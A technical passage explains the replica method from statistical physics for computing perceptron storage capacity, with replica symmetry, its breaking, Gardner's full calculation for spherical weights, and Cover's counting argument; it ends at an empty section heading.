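# The Replica Method for Neural Network Capacity, and When Replica Symmetry Holds

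## Storage capacity, the volume of solutions and the replica method

The storage capacity of a neural network is the largest amount of randomly labelled data that it can fit without error. In large networks, weights that fit all the data almost always exist slightly below this limit and almost never exist slightly above it. The replica method, a calculation from statistical physics, predicts the limit but does not prove it. It relies on a guess about how much the different networks that fit the same data resemble one another. The simplest guess, called replica symmetry, is correct for some networks and false for others. In several cases it gives the right limit even though there was no evident reason to trust it.

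The replica method came from the study of spin glasses, alloys in which randomly placed magnetic atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. In *50 years of spin glass theory*, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025) trace the theory to two 1975 papers, one of them their own, and describe how Giorgio Parisi corrected the replica calculation a few years later. Elizabeth Gardner applied the method to neural networks in 1987 and 1988.

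### The storage problem

The usual test case is the perceptron, a network with a single layer. It takes a pattern ξ, a list of N numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the spherical version, the N weights are real numbers whose squares add up to N, so the weight vector w lies on a sphere. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1.

Now take P patterns whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and toss a fair coin for the label y of each one. Nothing connects the labels to the patterns, so there is no rule to discover and no point in asking how the network would do on new data. The only question is whether some w fits all P labels. That amounts to P inequalities, one per pattern:

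y (w·ξ)/√N ≥ κ

κ is the margin. When κ = 0, the network only has to get each sign right. When κ is positive, it must do so with room to spare, so that small disturbances of the pattern don't change the output. When κ is negative, errors up to a certain size are allowed. Because a Gaussian vector and its negative are equally likely, one can multiply each pattern by its label and set all the labels to +1.

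The key parameter in large systems is the load α = P/N, the number of constraints per adjustable weight. The capacity threshold is the load at which the probability that some w satisfies every constraint drops from near one to near zero, as N and P grow together. Nakajima and Sun (2022), in *Sharp threshold sequence and universality for Ising perceptron models*, proved that this drop is abrupt for a broad family of perceptrons with binary weights, and that the distribution of the pattern entries does not affect the limiting behaviour. Their theorem does not locate the drop, and in principle its position could drift as N grows, which is why the title refers to a "sequence".

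*High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2025) illustrates the geometry of the solutions in three cases. On the sphere with κ = 0, each pattern removes a half-sphere and leaves a convex region, meaning that the shortest path between any two solutions consists of solutions. With κ < 0, each pattern removes a cap smaller than a half-sphere, so the remaining region need not be convex, and enough patterns can split it into disconnected pieces. Binary weight vectors are the corners of a cube, and the solutions are the corners inside the remaining region. A path between two of these solutions that changes one weight at a time may have to pass through corners that are not solutions.

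Gardner's idea was to measure the solution volume V, which is the fraction of weight vectors that satisfy every constraint or, for binary weights, the number of such vectors. The threshold is the load at which V vanishes. As Mézard (1989) stresses in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, this approach is attractive because it gives the capacity of the best possible network, whatever algorithm one might use to look for it.

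### Why the logarithm

V depends on the patterns, so it is a random quantity, and the obvious thing to compute is its mean. The mean is misleading. Suppose that V equals 1 with probability e^(−N) and e^(−3N) otherwise. For large N practically every data set has V = e^(−3N). But the mean is

E V = e^(−N) · 1 + (1 − e^(−N)) · e^(−3N) ≈ e^(−N),

which is larger than the typical value by a factor of e^(2N). Almost all of it comes from data sets that one would never meet. The average of the logarithm has no such trouble. The lucky data sets contribute log 1 = 0, the rest contribute −3N, and so (1/N) E log V tends to −3, the correct exponent.

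The solution volume behaves in much the same way. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain it by noting that V is roughly a product of many random factors, one for each constraint. A product of that sort has a lopsided distribution whose mean sits far above its most probable value, while its logarithm is a sum of many terms and clusters tightly around its own mean. So for nearly every data set V ≈ e^(Nφ), where

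φ = lim (1/N) E log V as N → ∞

is the free entropy. One reads the threshold off φ. For real-valued weights the surviving region can shrink without limit, so the sign of trouble is φ → −∞. For binary weights V is a count, a count below one is zero, and the threshold comes where φ reaches 0.

Physicists use two terms from metallurgy, calling the average of the logarithm "quenched" and the logarithm of the average "annealed". *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022) traces the distinction to Robert Brout, who argued in the late 1950s that impurities frozen into a sample call for the quenched average, because an experimenter has one particular sample, not a blend of all possible ones. Random training data are frozen in the same sense.

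At finite N, some data sets have no solution, and even one outcome with V = 0 makes E log V equal to −∞. Mézard uses a softened version of V, due to Gardner and Bernard Derrida, in which each violated constraint multiplies a weight vector's contribution by e^(−β) instead of by zero. This keeps the logarithm finite, and one lets β grow at the end of the calculation.

The annealed average is still worth having, because it is easy and it errs in a known direction. The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

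E log V ≤ log E V.

This is the source of the first-moment bound. Let p be the probability that one fixed weight vector satisfies one random constraint, which is just the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds κ. The patterns are independent, so for binary weights the expected number of solutions is 2^N p^(αN). Once that number tends to zero, solutions almost never exist, which yields

α_c ≤ log 2 / log(1/p).

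At κ = 0, p = 1/2 and the bound is α_c ≤ 1. Lucibello and Malatesta also argue from information theory that N binary weights, which hold N bits, cannot encode more than N random binary labels. The actual threshold is about 0.833. Between 0.833 and 1, the expected number of solutions grows exponentially with N although nearly every data set has none, as in the toy case. For spherical weights, the expected volume is p^(αN), which is positive at every load, so it does not by itself bound the capacity.

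### The replica identity and the four steps

To average the logarithm one needs some handle on it. The replica method gets one from an elementary fact: for small n, Vⁿ = e^(n log V) ≈ 1 + n log V, and therefore

E log V = lim (E Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

This identity is ordinary calculus. Charbonneau found that Frigyes Riesz used it to settle a question about inequalities that G. H. Hardy had raised in 1928, and that Mark Kac and the physicists Sam Edwards and Shang-keng Ma came upon it separately around 1970. They added a way to compute the right-hand side. When n is a positive integer, Vⁿ is the volume of all n-tuples of weight vectors w(1), …, w(n), called replicas, in which every member solves the same problem. We can calculate E Vⁿ for these n.

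Lucibello and Malatesta divide the work into four steps. The first is to replicate and average. Hold the n weight vectors fixed and draw a random pattern ξ. The n numbers w(a)·ξ/√N are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

q_ab = w(a)·w(b)/N,

equal to 1 when two replicas coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. So the probability that all n replicas satisfy the constraint depends on nothing but the matrix Q of overlaps. Call it p(Q). There are αN independent patterns, and p(Q) enters once for each of them. The average has removed the data altogether, at a price: the replicas started out as independent copies, and now they interact through Q.

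Next one sorts the n-tuples by their overlaps. The volume of those with a given matrix Q is about e^(N s(Q)), where s depends on the kind of weights (spherical or binary) and not on the constraints. Hence

E Vⁿ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ N [ s(Q) + α log p(Q) ] }.

The integral over N weights for each replica is now an integral over n(n − 1)/2 overlaps. Because the exponent is proportional to N, the overlap matrix that maximises the bracket dominates the integral when N is large. The third step, the saddle-point method, therefore replaces the integral with the largest value of its integrand. For n = 1 there are no overlaps, and the result is the same as in the first-moment calculation.

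The last step is to let n go to zero, and one cannot do that with a matrix of n rows until its entries follow some pattern that makes sense for every n. One therefore assumes a form for Q. Under replica symmetry (RS) all the off-diagonal entries equal a single number q. The bracket is then an explicit function of q and n, and dividing by n and setting n = 0 gives

φ = lim (1/n) extr [ s(Q) + α log p(Q) ] as n → 0.

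The notation is "extr", for extremum, because the maximum over q becomes a minimum when n lies between 0 and 1. In that range the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, is negative.

### What is not rigorous

The replica method extends the moments E Vⁿ from positive integers n to n = 0, but a function's values at the integers do not determine it in between. One can always add a multiple of sin(πn), which vanishes at every integer, an example that *Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* also uses. Carlson's theorem, from complex analysis, excludes such additions for functions that grow more slowly than e^(π|n|) in the right half of the complex plane. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (Ogure and Kabashima, 2008) points out that the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass fails this condition, because its moments grow like the exponential of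 |n|². The storage problem satisfies it. V is a fraction and never exceeds 1, so |E Vⁿ| ≤ 1 throughout the half-plane, and the same holds for the number of binary solutions divided by 2^N. The integer moments therefore determine the continuation for any finite N.

The more serious difficulty is the order of the limits. The definition of φ requires n → 0 at fixed N and only then N → ∞. The calculation goes the other way, since the saddle point needs large N from the start. The toy case shows what can go wrong. There

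E Vⁿ = e^(−N) + (1 − e^(−N)) e^(−3nN),

a perfectly smooth function of n. For every n above 1/3 the first term dominates, so (1/N) log E Vⁿ tends to −1 at all the positive integers. Anyone who had only those values would continue them as the constant −1. That cannot be right near n = 0, because V⁰ = 1 and the logarithm there must be zero. The true limit is −1 for n above 1/3 and −3n below it. It has a kink at n = 1/3 that no finite N shows, and the correct answer, −3, is the slope on the far side of the kink.

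Kinks of this sort occur in real models. Ogure and Kabashima studied the random energy model, in which each of 2^N states receives an independent random energy, and derived an exact formula for the moments at finite N and any complex n. In the discrete version of the model, Carlson's condition holds, so the continuation from integer n is unique, but at low temperature a kink still forms at some n_c < 1 as N → ∞. The replica-symmetric expression is correct above n_c but wrong below it, where the correct expression is a straight line through the origin, as in the toy case. They conclude that the kink, not any ambiguity in the continuation, causes replica symmetry breaking in these models. *The mean field theory of spin glasses* (2009) reports the same loss of smoothness in n at low temperature.

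The method first failed because of the guess about Q. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had given all pairs of replicas the same overlap, and the solution of their model had negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible for variables that take only two values. David Thouless, who refereed the paper, immediately suspected the equal overlaps. Charbonneau quotes his letter to Anderson of November 1975: "Hard to argue about this when n is zero, however." In 1978 Thouless and his student Jairo de Almeida showed that the symmetric solution is unstable: small differences among the overlaps grow instead of dying away. Parisi then let the overlaps differ according to a hierarchy. He obtained a lowest energy per spin of −0.7633, compared with about −0.76 in computer simulations and −0.798 in the symmetric calculation.

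De Almeida and Thouless's stability inequality is now a routine check on any replica-symmetric answer, but it covers only small departures from symmetry. A matrix far from the symmetric one may still be the right choice. Malatesta notes that this happens with binary weights, where the symmetric solution is stable but predicts a negative log-count beyond a certain load.

This has done little to discredit the replica method. Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and Charbonneau observes that mathematicians have confirmed replica results in many other cases through independent and laborious work. But these proofs don't justify the method itself, so each new model needs its own proof.

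### What the overlaps mean for the set of solutions

Physicists did not understand what the matrix Q represented until Parisi interpreted it in 1983. For a fixed data set, the overlap between two solutions drawn at random has a probability distribution, and the form assumed for Q is an assumption about that distribution.

Under RS, the overlap distribution is a single spike at q, so any two typical solutions have an overlap very close to q. For binary weights, this means that they differ in a fraction (1 − q)/2 of their entries. The solutions can be pictured as one cloud with no internal structure. It is normal for all pairs to be about equally far apart in high dimensions, where two random points on a sphere are nearly always close to perpendicular. As the load rises, the cloud contracts and q grows.

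Mézard rederived Gardner's result without replicas to show what the replica-symmetric assumption means physically. He used the cavity method, which adds one pattern or one weight to a large system and calculates the response. He found that the assumption combines two hypotheses. Across the set of solutions, different weights are almost uncorrelated, and so are the margins by which different constraints are satisfied. Under these hypotheses, w·ξ/√N for a new pattern ξ has a Gaussian distribution over the solutions with variance 1 − q, and the mean of that distribution varies from pattern to pattern with variance q. The whole RS formula follows. Convex sets of solutions satisfy the hypotheses, but convexity is not necessary. According to *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024), the set of solutions in any such model should be well connected and replica symmetric if there are few enough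 constraints.

One-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) allows two overlap values. It divides the n replicas into groups of m, with a large overlap q₁ between replicas in the same group and a smaller overlap q₀ between replicas in different groups. This corresponds to solutions that form separate clusters, where q₁ is the overlap between two solutions in the same cluster and q₀ is the overlap between two solutions in different clusters. A given replica shares its group with m − 1 of the other n − 1 replicas, a proportion of (m − 1)/(n − 1), which equals 1 − m at n = 0. So m becomes a number between 0 and 1, and 1 − m is the probability that two random solutions are in the same cluster.

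Binary weights produce an extreme form of this, known as frozen 1RSB. Werner Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that the typical islands are tiny, each with a number of solutions that is less than exponential in N, and so far apart that moving between them means changing a fixed fraction of all the weights. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) proves this for general binary perceptrons; earlier proofs covered only models with a special symmetry. Replica symmetry therefore does not imply that the solutions form a single cluster. In the frozen case, there are so many islands that two random solutions practically never share one, so the typical overlap takes a single value and the RS formula counts the solutions correctly right up to the threshold.

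In full replica symmetry breaking, islands of solutions divide endlessly into smaller islands, and the overlap of two random solutions can take a continuum of values. The calculation then requires a function q(x), with x running from 0 to 1, instead of a single number q. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024) treats two neural networks that need this function, the spherical perceptron with a negative margin and a two-layer network called the tree-committee machine. Earlier threshold estimates for both assumed RS or 1RSB and were only approximations. For the negative-margin perceptron, the paper also finds a regime with an "overlap gap", a range of values missing from the continuum, so that typical pairs of solutions are either fairly close or fairly distant but never in between.

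## The full calculation for real-valued weights with a non-negative margin

Gardner's calculation was for real-valued weights on the sphere of radius √N, with a margin κ ≥ 0. It is a good example for following the replica method from start to finish because the answer is known to be correct. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (Shcherbina and Tirozzi, 2001) proved it at every load, using the fact that the solutions form a convex region. At κ = 0, the threshold also agrees with the one found by counting labellings without replicas.

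Here V is the fraction of the sphere on which all P = αN inequalities hold, and F(α, κ) is the free entropy, the large-N limit of (1/N) E log V. The standard Gaussian density is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below x, and H(x) = 1 − Φ(x) is the probability that it lies above x.

### Averaging over the patterns

Draw n weight vectors w(1), …, w(n) independently and uniformly from the sphere. Averaged over the αN independent patterns, the probability that all n of them satisfy every constraint is

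E Vⁿ = ∫ dw(1) … dw(n) p(Q)^(αN).

Here p(Q) is the probability that a single random pattern ξ satisfies v_a ≥ κ for every replica a, where v_a = w(a)·ξ/√N. Each v_a is a sum of Gaussian numbers and is therefore Gaussian with mean zero. The covariances are

E v_a v_b = (1/N) Σ_ij w_i(a) w_j(b) E ξ_i ξ_j = (1/N) Σ_i w_i(a) w_i(b) = q_ab,

since E ξ_i ξ_j is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. These covariances determine p(Q) completely.

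For one replica, p = H(κ). For two replicas with overlap q and κ = 0, a classical formula for Gaussian pairs gives

p = 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π).

The probability p is 1/4 at q = 0, where the two replicas satisfy a constraint independently, each with probability 1/2. It is 1/2 at q = 1, where they are the same vector. Similar replicas tend to satisfy a constraint together, so p grows with the overlap q.

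### The weight term

Similar pairs are also rare. For a fixed w(1), the vectors whose overlap with it is q form a smaller sphere with one dimension fewer and radius √N · √(1 − q²). When N is large, the size of this sphere relative to the whole sphere is about (1 − q²)^(N/2). Here 1 − q² is the determinant of the 2 × 2 overlap matrix with ones on the diagonal and q elsewhere.

More replicas work the same way. Once the first a − 1 vectors are in place, the overlaps fix the component of w(a) that lies in their span, and only the perpendicular component can still rotate. Each new vector contributes the length of its perpendicular component, divided by √N, to the power N. The product of the squares of these relative lengths is det Q, so the share of n-tuples with overlap matrix Q is about e^(N s(Q)) with

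s(Q) = ½ log det Q.

*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term and gives the exact power of the determinant, (N − n − 1)/2, which is N/2 to leading order for large N. Malatesta derives the term differently, by imposing the definition of each overlap with a delta function and writing the delta functions as Fourier integrals. This introduces a second matrix of unknowns, conjugate to Q. Maximising over that matrix sets it to minus the inverse of Q, which leaves ½ log det Q plus a constant.

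Putting the two terms together,

E Vⁿ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ N [ ½ log det Q + α log p(Q) ] }.

The case n = 2 is already informative. With κ = 0 the exponent is

½ log(1 − q²) + α log(1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π)).

At q = 0 this equals −2α log 2, the exponent of (E V)². Its slope there is 2α/π, which is positive at every load above zero, so the maximum lies at some q > 0 and exceeds the value at q = 0. E V² is therefore larger than (E V)² by a factor exponential in N, which makes the mean misleading even at light loads.

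### Equal overlaps and the limit n → 0

Replica symmetry sets every off-diagonal entry of Q to the same number q. Such a matrix is easy to diagonalise. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)q, and the n − 1 directions perpendicular to it all have eigenvalue 1 − q. Therefore

log det Q = log(1 + (n − 1)q) + (n − 1) log(1 − q) = n log(1 − q) + log(1 + nq/(1 − q)).

In this form n is just a parameter, and nothing prevents it from being small. Since log(1 + x) ≈ x, dividing by n and letting n → 0 gives

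s(Q)/n → ½ [ log(1 − q) + q/(1 − q) ].

For the constraint term, we need n Gaussian numbers with variance 1 in which every pair has covariance q. One way to build them is to give all of them a common part:

v_a = −u√q + z_a √(1 − q),

where u and z_1, …, z_n are independent standard Gaussian numbers. (The minus sign is a convention. It makes no difference to the distribution, because u is symmetric.) Once u is known, the v_a are independent, and each exceeds κ with probability H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)). So

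p(Q) = E [ H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q))ⁿ ],

where the average is over u alone. Physicists usually do this step on the exponents inside the integral and call it a Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation, as Lucibello and Malatesta do in their notes. The number of replicas now appears only as a power. For small n, Hⁿ ≈ 1 + n log H, and so log p(Q) ≈ n E log H. Hence

F(α, κ) = min over 0 ≤ q ≤ 1 of { α E log H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)) + q/(2(1 − q)) + ½ log(1 − q) }.

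The calculation reduces a problem with N unknown weights and αN random constraints to minimising a function of one variable. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved that this expression is correct for loads below the threshold.

The maximum has become a minimum because the number of pairs of replicas is negative for n between 0 and 1. For small q, the weight term is about −n(n − 1)q²/4, which is negative for two or more replicas but becomes +q²/4 after dividing by n and taking n → 0. The constraint term rises with q for integer n ≥ 2, but it falls in the limit.

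### Reading the two terms

Mézard's cavity argument gives the constraint term a direct meaning. When a new pattern arrives, v has mean −u√q and variance 1 − q over the current solutions, so H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)) is the fraction of them that satisfy the new constraint. This fraction is close to 1 when u is very negative and close to 0 when u is large and positive.

One can make this exact. At the minimising q, a small change in q has no effect on F to first order, so the derivative of F with respect to α is just the coefficient of α:

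dF/dα = E log H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)).

Each additional pattern therefore multiplies V by a random factor whose logarithm has this mean. For the first pattern, q = 0, and at κ = 0 the factor is exactly 1/2. Later patterns shrink V more. When q = 1/2 and κ = 0, the surviving fraction is H(u), which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 because applying a random variable's own distribution function to it gives a uniform variable. The average of log x from 0 to 1 is −1, so a new pattern then typically shrinks V by a factor of e.

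The term α E log H, evaluated at the final q, counts every pattern as if it reduced the log volume of solutions by as much as the last one did. Earlier patterns reduced it by less, and the other two terms, whose sum is never negative, correct for this.

To find q one sets the derivative of the bracket to zero, which gives

q = α(1 − q) E [ (φ(x)/H(x))² ], with x = (u√q + κ)/√(1 − q).

Malatesta solves this equation numerically by inserting a guess for q on the right-hand side and using each result as the next guess. One can also choose q first and calculate the load from it. At κ = 0, q ≈ 2α/π when the load is small. The overlap reaches 0.5 at α ≈ 0.84, 0.8 at α ≈ 1.45 and 0.9 at α ≈ 1.70. Two random solutions are therefore perpendicular at zero load, 60° apart at α ≈ 0.84 and about 26° apart at α ≈ 1.70.

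The middle case makes a convenient worked example, since the average is known exactly there. With α = 0.839 and q = 1/2,

F = 0.839 · (−1) + ½ [ 1 + log(1/2) ] = −0.839 + 0.153 = −0.686.

For 1,000 weights and 839 patterns, the typical solution volume is thus about e^(−686) of the sphere, up to factors that are not exponential in N. The mean volume is 2^(−839), or about e^(−582), which is larger by a factor of around 10⁴⁵. Setting q = 0 in the bracket also gives −0.582, the mean volume's exponent per weight. For any load and margin, the bracket at q = 0 equals the annealed exponent, α log H(κ). The minimum over q cannot be higher than this, consistent with Jensen's inequality.

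### Where the volume vanishes

The capacity threshold is the load at which F falls to −∞, and one finds it by looking at the bracket near q = 1. There √(1 − q) is tiny, so the argument of H is huge. If u > −κ it tends to +∞, and the Gaussian tail gives log H(x) ≈ −x²/2. If u < −κ it tends to −∞, where H is practically 1 and its logarithm vanishes. Only the first kind of u contributes, and

E log H ≈ −E[(u + κ)₊²] / (2(1 − q)),

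where (u + κ)₊ means u + κ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The weight term diverges at the same rate, as 1/(2(1 − q)). The bracket near q = 1 is therefore about

( 1 − α E[(u + κ)₊²] ) / (2(1 − q)).

Everything depends on the sign of the numerator. When α is small it is positive, the bracket shoots up to +∞ at q = 1, and the minimum sits safely at some q < 1. When α is large it is negative, the bracket plunges to −∞, and so does F. The threshold lies where the numerator is zero:

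1/α_c(κ) = E[(u + κ)₊²].

What happens to q on the way there depends on the next largest terms, which are logarithmic. The weight term contributes ½ log(1 − q). The tail approximation, taken one order further, is log H(x) ≈ −x²/2 − log x, and the −log x contributes ½ α Φ(κ) log(1 − q), because u exceeds −κ with probability Φ(κ). Minimising the sum of the leading and the logarithmic terms over q gives

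1 − q ≈ (1 − α/α_c) / (1 + αΦ(κ)).

So as the load approaches the threshold, q rises to 1 and 1 − q shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap in load. At κ = 0 the right-hand side is close to (2 − α)/4. The region of solutions contracts to a point, and its volume goes to zero faster than any exponential in N, which a count of binary solutions cannot do.

The average itself is a routine integral. Expanding the square and integrating from −κ upwards, one needs three pieces:

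∫ φ(u) du = Φ(κ), ∫ u φ(u) du = φ(κ), ∫ u² φ(u) du = Φ(κ) − κφ(κ).

Multiplying these by κ², 2κ and 1 and adding them up gives

1/α_c(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ).

*Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) re-proved many of the known results on this model in a simpler framework. The formula gives only an upper bound on the threshold when κ < 0.

E[(u + κ)₊²] is the mean squared shortfall from the margin κ for a weight vector chosen independently of the data. For such a vector, v is a standard Gaussian variable for each pattern, and the shortfall is κ − v when v is below κ and zero otherwise. Multiplying the mean by P gives the expected total squared shortfall over the data set, and the threshold is the point at which this total equals N, the squared length of the weight vector.

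### What the numbers mean

| Margin κ | 1/α_c | α_c | Patterns for 1,000 weights | Of these, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.040 | 0.961 | 961 | 665 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.520 | 520 | 437 |
| 2 | 4.994 | 0.200 | 200 | 196 |

A perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit random labels on about 2,000 patterns if it only has to get the signs right. Requiring a margin of 0.5 reduces that number by more than half, and a margin of 2 reduces it by nine tenths. For large κ, almost every pattern starts below the margin, so Φ(κ) is nearly 1 and the threshold is close to 1/(1 + κ²).

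κ is easiest to judge against noise. If every entry of a pattern receives an independent Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation σ, then v changes by a Gaussian amount that also has standard deviation σ, because the squared weights add up to N. With κ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a stored pattern would have to suffer a two-standard-deviation accident before its label flipped, which has a probability of at most 2.3%. With κ = 0, a pattern stored right at the boundary flips half the time under any noise at all.

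Many patterns sit at the boundary. Near the threshold, all solutions are nearly the same vector, so each pattern has nearly a single value of v. If the mean of v without that pattern's constraint is above κ, adding the constraint changes nothing. If the mean is below κ, the constraint raises v just to κ. This happens with probability Φ(κ), which gives the last column of the table. At κ = 0 there are 1,000 active constraints for 1,000 weights, about as many as are needed to determine a point. The active patterns are called support vectors in machine learning.

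The formula also gives the largest margin for a fixed load. With as many patterns as weights (α = 1), this margin is κ ≈ 0.47.

Gardner was originally interested in an associative memory, a network of N neurons in which each neuron receives input from all the others. The network stores a pattern if it stays in that state once there. Mézard explains that when the weight from neuron i to neuron j is independent of the weight from j to i, this condition splits into a separate one for each neuron. Each neuron is then a perceptron with its own set of about N weights, and the network can store about 2N random patterns. A larger margin lets the network recover a stored pattern from a more heavily corrupted version.

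### Cover's count of separable labellings

The value 2 was known long before Gardner. Thomas Cover published the argument in 1965, and had set out most of it a year earlier in a report for the US Air Force, Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. He asked how many of the 2^P labellings of P given patterns a perceptron with N weights can produce, a number written here as C(P, N).

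In the plane (N = 2), we can count the labellings by rotating the weight vector through a full circle. Each pattern changes its label twice, when the weight vector is perpendicular to it, so 2P different labellings appear. That is 6 of the 8 possible labellings for three patterns, and 8 of 16 for four.

In higher dimensions Cover adds patterns one at a time. Take a labelling of P patterns that some weight vector produces, and add another pattern. The weight vector gives the newcomer one label or the other, so at least one extension of the labelling is possible. Both are possible precisely when one can move the weight vector from one side to the other without disturbing the old labels, and then somewhere in between lies a weight vector that still produces the old labels and is perpendicular to the new pattern. Vectors perpendicular to a given pattern form a space of N − 1 dimensions, so there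 are C(P, N − 1) labellings of this sort. Hence

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle. Starting from C(1, N) = 2, since a single pattern can receive either label, it leads to the formula

C(P, N) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} binom(P − 1, k),

where binom(P − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of P − 1. Cover points out that several people had proved the theorem before him and that the method goes back to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. His own contribution was to see what it implies for the capacity of a learning machine.

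Now set P = 2N. The binomial coefficients binom(2N − 1, k) run from k = 0 to k = 2N − 1 and are symmetric about the middle. The sum covers exactly the first half of them and equals half of 2^(2N−1). So

C(2N, N) = 2 · 2^(2N−2) = 2^(2N−1),

which is half of all 2^(2N) labellings. With twice as many patterns as weights, a random labelling is separable with probability exactly one half, for every N.

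For other values of P, the fraction C(P, N)/2^P is the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin show at most N − 1 heads. If patterns with random labels are added one at a time, the number that the perceptron can fit before it first fails has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get N heads. Its mean is 2N and its standard deviation, which sets the width of the transition, is √(2N). For 1,000 weights, the mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 45. A random labelling of 1,900 patterns is separable about 99% of the time, and one of 2,100 patterns about 1.5% of the time. The transition narrows relative to N as N grows. *On the capacity of neural networks* (Cruciani, 2022) plots the fraction against P/N and shows it sharpening into a step at 2.

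The threshold applies to typical labellings. The perceptron can produce every one of the 2^P labellings only up to P = N. Between P = N and P = 2N, there are labellings it cannot produce, but their share of the total vanishes as N grows.

Cover's argument also shows that the capacity depends on the number of weights, not the number of inputs. A perceptron can also take products of its inputs, which allows curved boundaries between the classes. For example, ten inputs, their squares and pairwise products, and a constant make 66 quantities with one weight each, so the capacity is 132 patterns. Cover stated the capacity as 2 patterns per variable weight, which agreed with what J. Koford and B. Brown had found in experiments.

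The agreement at κ = 0 tests the replica calculation because the two derivations are independent, but it tests only one point of the curve. The counting argument gives neither the solution volume nor the overlap q, and it does not extend to κ > 0, where the lengths of the patterns and the angles between them matter. Cruciani adds that similar counting becomes much harder for networks of several perceptrons or for other output functions, which is why researchers turn to statistical mechanics.

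The replica calculation adapts more easily because the weight term is purely geometric and only the constraint term depends on the task. Benatti and colleagues study a perceptron whose output oscillates like a sine wave instead of switching once from −1 to +1. They keep ½ log det Q and replace the condition v ≥ κ with the condition that the sine be positive. They recover α_c = 2 when the oscillation is infinitely slow and find that the capacity grows without limit as it speeds up. The calculated capacity may be wrong, however, because the allowed values of v form many separate intervals and the problem is no longer convex. They list replica symmetry breaking as something still to explore.

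### Why the pattern distribution hardly matters

Gaussian patterns made the average over ξ trivial, but the result does not require them. The patterns enter only through the joint distribution of v_1, …, v_n, and each v_a is a sum of N small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, such sums become Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms, so only the means and covariances matter.

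Patterns with entries ±1 show how this works in detail. A joint distribution is determined by its characteristic function, the average of exp(−i Σ_a y_a v_a) for arbitrary numbers y_a. For ±1 entries that average is a product of cosines, one for each position j in the pattern:

∏_j cos( Σ_a y_a w_j(a)/√N ).

The argument of each cosine is of order 1/√N. Since log cos ε ≈ −ε²/2 for small ε, the product is about

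exp( −½ Σ_ab y_a y_b q_ab ),

which is the characteristic function of a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Q, exactly as before. The next term in the expansion of log cos ε is −ε⁴/12. Summed over the N positions it is of order 1/N. Even after multiplication by the αN patterns it adds only a constant to an exponent proportional to N. Lucibello and Malatesta set the general case as an exercise: for any distribution with independent entries, only the first two moments matter. A variance other than 1 merely rescales the margin, so that entries with standard deviation σ turn κ into κ/σ.

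The expansion assumes that no single weight is large enough to dominate the sum. Typical points on the sphere satisfy this assumption, but near the threshold the solutions occupy so small a part of the sphere that they might not. For ±1 patterns, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved directly that the formula from the Gaussian calculation holds.

At κ = 0, Cover's theorem is much more general. It requires only that the patterns be in general position (any N of them are linearly independent) and that the labels be fair coin tosses. The entries may be correlated or have infinite variance, and the threshold is still 2. With a positive margin, correlations matter. If the entries of a pattern have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance of v_a and v_b becomes w(a)·Σw(b)/N, and the calculation has to be redone with this covariance.

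## Why convexity makes the replica-symmetric answer exact

The calculation for non-negative margins assumed that every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap. Convexity makes this a theorem for κ ≥ 0. When the solution set is convex and something also keeps it from being long and thin, the overlap between two randomly drawn solutions is almost the same for every draw. Of the several proofs, one gives the full formula for the solution volume, another gives only the capacity threshold, and the most general gives only the behaviour of the overlaps.

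### From the sphere to the ball

A sphere is not convex, since the midpoint of two of its points lies inside it. For κ ≥ 0 one can get around this by admitting shorter weight vectors, so that w ranges over the solid ball |w|² ≤ N. Suppose that a vector of length r√N, with 0 < r ≤ 1, satisfies every constraint. Stretching it to length √N multiplies each w·ξ/√N by 1/r, and

(1/r) · (w·ξ/√N) ≥ κ/r ≥ κ.

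The stretched vector is therefore a solution on the sphere. Each constraint restricts the weight vector to a half-space. Half-spaces and balls are convex, so any intersection of them is also convex.

The solution volume hardly changes either. At radius r√N, a margin of κ is as hard to achieve as a margin of κ/r on the full sphere. So if V(κ) is the solution volume on the sphere, the solutions fill a fraction

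∫₀¹ N r^(N−1) V(κ/r) dr

of the ball. Both factors favour values of r close to 1, and N r^(N−1) is negligible unless r is within a few multiples of 1/N of it. The two fractions thus have the same exponent per weight wherever the free entropy is a continuous function of κ.

The trick fails when κ < 0. The zero vector then satisfies every constraint at any load, so the ball problem always has a solution, whether or not the sphere problem does. Stretching w also makes negative values of w·ξ/√N more negative, which can break constraints that were satisfied. If κ = −0.5, a pattern with w·ξ/√N = −0.3 meets the constraint, but doubling the length of w lowers the value to −0.6, which violates it.

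### Why curvature rules out separate clusters

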